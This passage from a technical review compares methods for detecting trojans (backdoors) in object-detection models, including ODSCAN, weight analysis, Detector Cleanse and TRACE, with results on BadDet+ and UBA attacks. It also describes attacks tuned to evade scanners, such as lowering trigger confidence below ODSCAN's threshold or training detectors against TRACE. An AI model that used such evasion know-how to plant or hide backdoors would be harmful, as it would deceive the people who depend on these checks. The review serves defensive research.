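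Weight analysis is also fast. Cheng and colleagues report that trained classifiers scan a model in a few seconds, compared with about seven minutes for ODSCAN. Because weight analysis doesn't assume that the trigger is a small patch or sits near an object, it could in principle find trojans missed by trigger inversion.

Before the scanner can be used, someone has to train dozens of clean and trojaned detectors for each architecture, and their trojans have to resemble the attacker's. An attacker who knows about the scanner can also adjust the weights to evade it. The scanner gives only a probability, whereas trigger inversion produces a patch that the user can paste into a picture to see whether the detector stops finding the bear.

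Reese and colleagues suggest combining the two, with weight analysis as a quick first check. For a repository of 1,000 detectors, ODSCAN would take about 117 hours on one machine. If a weight scan taking five seconds per model sent only the most suspicious fifth to ODSCAN, the total would be about 25 hours. But ODSCAN would never examine the models that the first scan cleared, so if the weight scan did no better than chance, as in Round 13, the combination would miss about 80% of the trojaned models.

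### Experiments that would decide

Researchers can test some of these explanations because NIST has released all of Round 13's models. They could cross-validate the linear method within the test split alone, choosing the weights in each fold without using the models held out for testing. If the method worked there, the difference between the training and test splits would be the likely cause of the failure. If it didn't, they could train on both splits together, about 100 models per architecture, and evaluate on the holdout models, as Huster and colleagues did for Round 9. A large improvement would suggest that the method had too few training models.

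Separating the influence of images, effects and capacity requires new models. One could start from Round 10's design and change one thing at a time, for example by adding the two new effects but keeping the COCO images, or by varying only the size of the network. Each version would need the same number of training models.

Two teams could test the shortcut argument by starting from the same public detector and making trojans independently, with their own triggers, training settings and software. Each team would also fine-tune clean detectors with its own settings, so that a scanner couldn't succeed just by recognizing the team. If a scanner trained on the first team's models still had an AUC near 0.96 on the second team's, it would have learned something general about trojans. If its AUC stayed high on new models from the first team but fell to about 0.5 on the second team's, it would have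 learned how the first team makes trojans.

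## Tests beyond the TrojAI models: other attacks and triggered images

Most of the evidence about model scanners comes from TrojAI's own detectors. In their main experiments, Cheng and colleagues tested ODSCAN on 694 models, 594 from the two TrojAI rounds and 100 that they trained themselves to try attacks TrojAI doesn't include. Other groups have also trained their own trojaned detectors, some to study the different problem of telling whether an image contains a trigger.

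### ODSCAN on two other attacks

One of the new attacks was BadDet's global relabelling. Cheng and colleagues illustrate it with a street scene in which a trigger in the corner makes the detector label a pedestrian, a car, a sign and a traffic light all as "bus".

The other attack's trigger is a pair of ordinary objects in the same picture, such as a traffic light and a sign, instead of a patch. When both are present, the detector labels the traffic light "bus", or reports a bus where there is only background. The attacker changes the annotations but not the training images, so looking through the images would reveal no strange pattern.

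| Attack | Detector | Trojaned models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global relabelling | SSD | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Global relabelling | Faster R-CNN | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Global relabelling | YOLOv3 | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Two objects, relabelling | SSD | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Two objects, relabelling | Faster R-CNN | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Two objects, injection | SSD | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
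| Two objects, injection | Faster R-CNN | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

ODSCAN found 68 of the 70 trojaned models. The paper's totals allow for only 30 clean models outside TrojAI, so the same ten clean models of each type must appear in several rows.

Global relabelling is in one way easier to find than a typical TrojAI trojan, because the trigger works on every class and the scanner can therefore find it through any pair with the right target class.

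Cheng and colleagues explain the result for two-object triggers by noting that one object acts as the trigger for the other, so the scanner can reconstruct a patch that looks like the first object. This reconstruction is probably easier in the synthetic TrojAI scenes used for these tests than in real photographs, because a traffic sign in those scenes seems to be a fixed design pasted onto a street. A person or a dog looks different in every picture, and it is unclear whether ODSCAN could reconstruct a trigger of that kind.

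### What ten models can show

A scanner can score 10 out of 10 even if its true detection rate is much lower. One that detects only 74% of such trojans would still find all ten about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). On TrojAI's synthetic images, ODSCAN flagged 3 of 16 clean SSD models, and a scanner with that false alarm rate would flag none of ten clean models about 13% of the time. The perfect score on clean SSD models therefore doesn't show that ODSCAN raises fewer false alarms on them than on TrojAI's.

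ODSCAN's developers also made these models, so they chose the triggers and training settings and knew which models had trojans. The tests varied the attack and added one type of detector, YOLOv3, but the images came from TrojAI, so there were no new kinds of scenes. The results are good evidence that ODSCAN can find more than the four effects in TrojAI, but they don't give a reliable detection rate for models from other sources.

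ODSCAN's success with global relabelling is consistent with its failure on the scene-wide trojans that Wang and colleagues tested. BadDet's global attack also affects a whole scene, but it still has one target class that the scanner can search for. Wang and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, so an independent replication of their result would be useful.

### Attackers who know about ODSCAN

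ODSCAN scans for one effect at a time, so Cheng and colleagues tested whether a trojan with several effects could escape it. They tried three combinations, such as making one object appear and another disappear, with ten trojaned SSD models for each. ODSCAN detected all 30 trojaned models, because each effect gave it another chance to find the trojan, and it raised no false alarms on ten clean models.

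Lowering the trojan's confidence was a more serious challenge. The example in which the attacker aimed for a confidence of 0.8 was one of four:

| Intended confidence | Confidence with the reconstructed trigger |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 0.80 | 0.73 |
| 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 0.51 | 0.50 |

All four reconstructed triggers worked on every test image, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that ODSCAN withstands this attack. But ODSCAN normally requires a confidence of at least 0.8, so it would have missed three of the four. Lowering the threshold to 0.49 would catch them but would also let through more of the accidental patches the threshold is meant to exclude.

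### BadDet+ and the defences it survived

Dunnett and colleagues' experiments with BadDet+ show how strong the trojans in a benchmark are likely to be, although they didn't test any scanners. They used FCOS, Faster R-CNN and DINO on COCO. For traffic signs, they added YOLOv5, trained on the Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset, and also tested the detectors on photographs of real signs with physical triggers.

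On COCO, BadDet+ made 97% to 98% of triggered objects disappear with all three detectors. The older attack UBA made 29% disappear with FCOS, 44% with Faster R-CNN and 98% with DINO.

BadDet+ reduced mAP on clean images by about one point for FCOS and Faster R-CNN, and by six points for DINO (from 50.4 to 44.4). A buyer who knew DINO's usual mAP might notice the drop.

The next table compares digital and physical triggers on traffic signs, with results averaged over fixed positions. In the relabelling columns, "relabelled" means the detector output the target class, and "true class lost" means it no longer output the correct one.

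| Detector | Suppressed, digital | Suppressed, physical | Relabelled, digital | Relabelled, physical | True class lost, physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 94% | 60% | 96% | 85% | 56% |
| Faster R-CNN | 95% | 62% | 98% | 90% | 73% |
| DINO | 98% | 85% | 96% | 82% | 81% |
| YOLOv5 | 93% | 66% | 92% | 68% | 69% |

A suppressing trigger succeeds only if the true class disappears, so the fair comparison is with the last column. On that comparison, relabelling and suppression are within about four percentage points of each other for every detector except Faster R-CNN. If the last column is ignored, relabelling seems to carry over to physical triggers better than suppression does, at least for FCOS and Faster R-CNN.

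Dunnett and colleagues then tried to remove the trojans by fine-tuning the traffic-sign detectors on 50 or 100 clean images, about 2% or 4% of the training data. They repeated this with ten random selections of images. They used ordinary fine-tuning and sharpness-aware minimization, a variant which favours weights that can change slightly without much effect on the loss.

Neither method reliably countered suppression or relabelling. The attack success rate (ASR) for BadDet+ suppression stayed above 40% in most cases. Relabelling also remained a serious threat, except when the second method was used against the original BadDet attack on FCOS. The original attack generally survived fine-tuning better than BadDet+, except on FCOS.

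These results don't show that one effect is harder to remove than the other. The success rate for suppression includes ordinary misses, and a detector fine-tuned on 50 images might miss more signs in general. Such misses were rare before fine-tuning, since a Faster R-CNN model with the UBA attack missed only 4% of signs with triggers in fixed positions. Separating the remaining trojan from new errors would require the miss rate without triggers after fine-tuning.

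Compressing the images as JPEGs before detection didn't solve the problem either. In tests on FCOS and DINO, no setting greatly reduced attack success without substantially reducing accuracy. At the best compromise for relabelling, the attack success rate was still above 60%.

### Detector Cleanse: checking an image for a trigger

Detector Cleanse, which Chan and colleagues introduced along with the BadDet attacks, examines each image while the detector is in use. It blends pieces of 100 clean objects, one at a time, into every box the detector reports. For each blend, it calculates the entropy of the class probabilities, which is low when one class dominates.

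If a trigger has made the detector report a "person", the answer should still be "person" after someone blends in part of a zebra or a kite, so the entropy stays low. A normal box changes more. With a suppressing trigger, the entropy should be unusually high, because the trigger cancels the object's features and leaves no clear winner. The method therefore flags an image if the average entropy of any box falls outside the interval

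m − Δ ≤ average entropy ≤ m + Δ

Here m is the typical entropy of clean boxes, and Δ controls how much variation the user accepts. Chan and colleagues set m to 0.51.

They tested the method on Faster R-CNN with 500 clean and 500 triggered images from PASCAL VOC for each attack. These are the results for Δ = 0.3:

| Effect | Accuracy | Triggered images missed | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
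| Injection | 91.0% | 8.2% | 9.8% |
| Regional relabelling | 88.6% | 12.4% | 10.4% |
| Suppression | 87.3% | 15.4% | 10.0% |

The error rates in the paper are half as large as those in the table. In the paper, the accuracy and the two error rates always add up to exactly 100%, so they must be shares of all 1,000 images. The table gives the error rates as shares of the 500 triggered or 500 clean images. Accuracy was lowest for global relabelling, at 82.6%.

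Some of the missed images may have been harmless. Chan and colleagues attribute the misses in the suppression attack to triggers that failed to lower the object detector's confidence in the object. The miss still counts as an error because the trigger is present, but the object detector still reports the person. A user who cares about consequences would want separate results for triggers that worked.

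Chan and colleagues also adapted two older methods. STRIP, which likewise blends images and measures entropy, missed at least 30% of triggered images when set to flag 5% of clean ones. One-pixel signature, which classifies whole models, got 17 of 30 detectors right, barely more than the 15 expected from guessing.

### TRACE: changing the background and moving a stop sign

In *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) object that Detector Cleanse assumes the user knows details of the attack. Their alternative, TRACE, combines two tests and needs only the detector's final output and some public images.

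In the background test, TRACE blends faint pictures of other scenes into the image and measures how much the confidence of each box varies. Detectors rely partly on context, so their confidence in a car changes when a picture of a volcano is blended into the road around it. Their confidence in a trigger that they report as a "person" depends much less on the surroundings. In one example, it had a variance of only 0.008 across 50 backgrounds.

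Some normal objects are just as stable, particularly stop signs, which all look alike. TRACE therefore compares each suspicious object with a reference picture of its class and ignores the object if the two are similar enough. A real stop sign passes this check, but a chessboard patch that the detector classifies as a person shouldn't.

The background test can't find a suppressed object because there is no box to measure, so TRACE pastes small stop signs at different positions in the image. The detector finds the signs almost anywhere on a clean image, but its confidence in a sign drops sharply close to a suppressing trigger. If a sign covers the trigger, the confidence recovers and the detector can find the hidden object again.

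The final score is

score = σ(Vₚ) − σ(V_b), with σ(v) = 1 / (1 + e^−v)

where Vₚ is the variation as the stop signs move and V_b is the smallest variance among the boxes as the background changes. Suppose a triggered image has Vₚ = 0.10 and V_b = 0.008, and a clean one has Vₚ = 0.02 and V_b = 0.05. Their scores are 0.023 and −0.007, so a threshold of 0 separates them.

Zhang and colleagues tested TRACE on COCO, PASCAL VOC and synthetic traffic signs, with YOLOv5, DETR and Faster R-CNN. They used seven attacks, including BadDet's four. All combinations would make 63 trojaned models, which is the number in their conclusion, though they mention 42 elsewhere. The table gives the ROC-AUC on COCO, with the two relabelling attacks averaged:

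| Attack | YOLOv5 | DETR | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Relabelling | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Suppression of one class | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Suppression of any class | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Suppression when two ordinary objects appear together | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Suppression across the scene | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Average of the seven attacks | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
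| Detector Cleanse, average | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

Suppression wasn't consistently harder to detect than the other effects. TRACE did worst when the trigger was made up of ordinary objects, presumably because such a trigger is harder to tell apart from normal content.

The other four baselines, all from image classification, averaged between 0.46 and 0.60. Zhang and colleagues also report F1, which combines precision and recall, but those figures can mislead. Detector Cleanse had an average F1 of about 0.67 on COCO, the same score a method would get by flagging every image if half the test images had triggers.

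TRACE is also slow. Its recommended settings use 30 backgrounds and 50 rounds of stop signs, so the detector runs about 80 extra times per image. That may be acceptable for a batch of photographs but would be difficult for live video.

Zhang and colleagues then trained detectors to evade TRACE, with different amounts of emphasis on evasion. Each cell gives TRACE's AUC followed by the attack success rate:

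| Effect | Least emphasis | More emphasis | Most emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection | 0.94, 98% | 0.75, 84% | 0.62, 73% |
| Suppression | 0.85, 89% | 0.58, 75% | 0.59, 58% |
| Relabelling | 0.93, 95% | 0.70, 81% | 0.61, 68% |

They conclude that evading detection lowers the attack's success rate too much. This is hard to accept for suppression, because in the middle column TRACE does little better than chance and the trigger still works three times out of four.

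### Why an image AUC isn't a model AUC

TRACE's average AUC of 0.90 on YOLOv5 and ODSCAN's AUC of 0.926 in Round 13 measure different things. ODSCAN's AUC is the probability that it scores a random trojaned detector above a random clean one. TRACE's is the probability that, for a given trojaned detector, it scores a random image with the trigger above a random image without it.

All the detectors in the image tests had trojans, so the results don't show how TRACE or Detector Cleanse would perform on a clean detector, which is presumably the usual case. Some images would still get high scores, and the user would have to decide whether the model had a trojan.

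The sample sizes aren't comparable either. A test with 1,000 images can measure performance on one trojaned detector quite precisely, but for a claim about trojans in general, the number of separately trained detectors matters more.

False alarms also add up faster for a method that checks every image than for a scanner that runs once per model. A scanner with a false positive rate of 1% wrongly rejects one clean model in a hundred. An image method with the same rate, on a camera that takes 30 pictures a second, would raise more than 1,000 false alarms an hour. At Chan and colleagues' figure of about 10%, it would raise about three every second.

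A buyer also can't easily turn an image method into a scanner. TRACE needs an image that contains the trigger, and a buyer checking a model before deployment usually doesn't have one.

### What the test models leave out

TrojAI's two rounds contain no models from YOLO, a popular family of detectors. Cheng et al. added YOLOv3, and Zhang et al. and Dunnett et al. used YOLOv5, which dates from 2020. Later versions may behave differently, particularly those that don't need non-maximum suppression.

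Open-vocabulary detectors, which find whatever the user describes in words, are a larger gap. Raj and Arora put trojans into one such model, Grounding DINO. In their scenario, a user with a few hundred annotated images pays someone else to adapt the model to those images. The attacker adds the trojan during this adaptation by tuning prompts, which are small learned inputs that steer the model.

ODSCAN and Django choose pairs from a fixed list of classes, which an open-vocabulary detector doesn't have. A user who wanted to cover 1,000 possible descriptions would have 999,000 ordered pairs to check. Weight analysis would also need a new collection of clean and trojaned prompts to learn from.

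Physical triggers are also rare in these tests. Reese and colleagues, like Cheng and colleagues, justify patches by citing physical attacks, but TrojAI's evaluators inserted their patches digitally. Dunnett and colleagues' results suggest this matters, since suppression on FCOS fell from 94% with digital triggers to 60% with physical ones. A model can therefore pass a digital test of attack success even if its trigger often fails on a real sign.

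Attacks aimed at a particular scanner appear mainly in papers by its developers. TrojAI's near-miss decoys make triggers harder to reconstruct, but the evaluators didn't train the models to defeat ODSCAN or any other entry. Models that an independent group trained to defeat a particular scanner would be a much harder test than the ones Cheng and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues set for themselves.

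Newer scanners haven't closed these gaps. Wang and colleagues describe MIA, which checks for disagreement between the two stages of a detector such as Faster R-CNN. It can't examine one-stage models, and it assumes that only one stage contains the trojan. Wang and colleagues' own scanner works with more types of detector, but they tested it on models they had trained themselves, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those on the TrojAI leaderboard.

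### Same attack, different results

Research on adversarial attacks, which fool a detector without tampering with its training, has a similar problem. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, found it nearly impossible to compare existing methods thoroughly because the papers used different datasets, success measures and limits on image changes, and gave the attacker different amounts of information about the model.

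Results for the same method also differ between Trojan studies. Chan and colleagues tested Detector Cleanse on Faster R-CNN and reported an accuracy of 91% for injection triggers. Zhang and colleagues tested it on the same attack and type of detector and reported an AUC of 0.59. Chan and colleagues used PASCAL VOC and Zhang and colleagues used COCO, and their settings may also have differed. An accuracy can't be converted directly into an AUC, but if a method gives only yes-or-no answers and is right 91% of the time on an even mix of triggered and clean images, its AUC on those images must be at least 0.91.

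UBA is an even clearer case, because the dataset and detector are the same. *Untargeted Backdoor Attack against Object Detection* (2022), the paper that introduced it, reports its effect on Faster R-CNN with COCO, and Dunnett and colleagues repeated the experiment:

| Test | mAP without triggers | mAP with triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Original paper | 36.9 | 10.6 |
| Dunnett and colleagues | 20.4 | 3.8 |

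In the original test, the trojaned detector worked almost normally on clean images. When Dunnett and colleagues repeated the test, their detector lost nearly half its accuracy on clean images, so a buyer would probably have rejected it without any scan. They used a blue square instead of the original white patch. They also say the original paper altered 25% of the training data, but it altered 5%. If they trained with the larger share, that could explain much of the lost accuracy.

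The original paper also reports that UBA survives fine-tuning, because mAP with triggers stayed below 15 afterwards, but this doesn't show how many objects the detector missed. The paper's test with physical triggers consists of example pictures of objects such as scissors and a phone, without a success rate.

Winter and colleagues address the problem for adversarial attacks by running them under the same conditions and measuring errors of position and class separately. Their benchmark excludes patches, so it can't be used for most trojans without changes. They found that modern attacks transferred poorly to transformer-based detectors such as DINO, so results for older architectures can't be assumed to hold for newer ones. In Dunnett and colleagues' tests, however, the trojan attack UBA made more than twice as many objects disappear on DINO as on Faster R-CNN.
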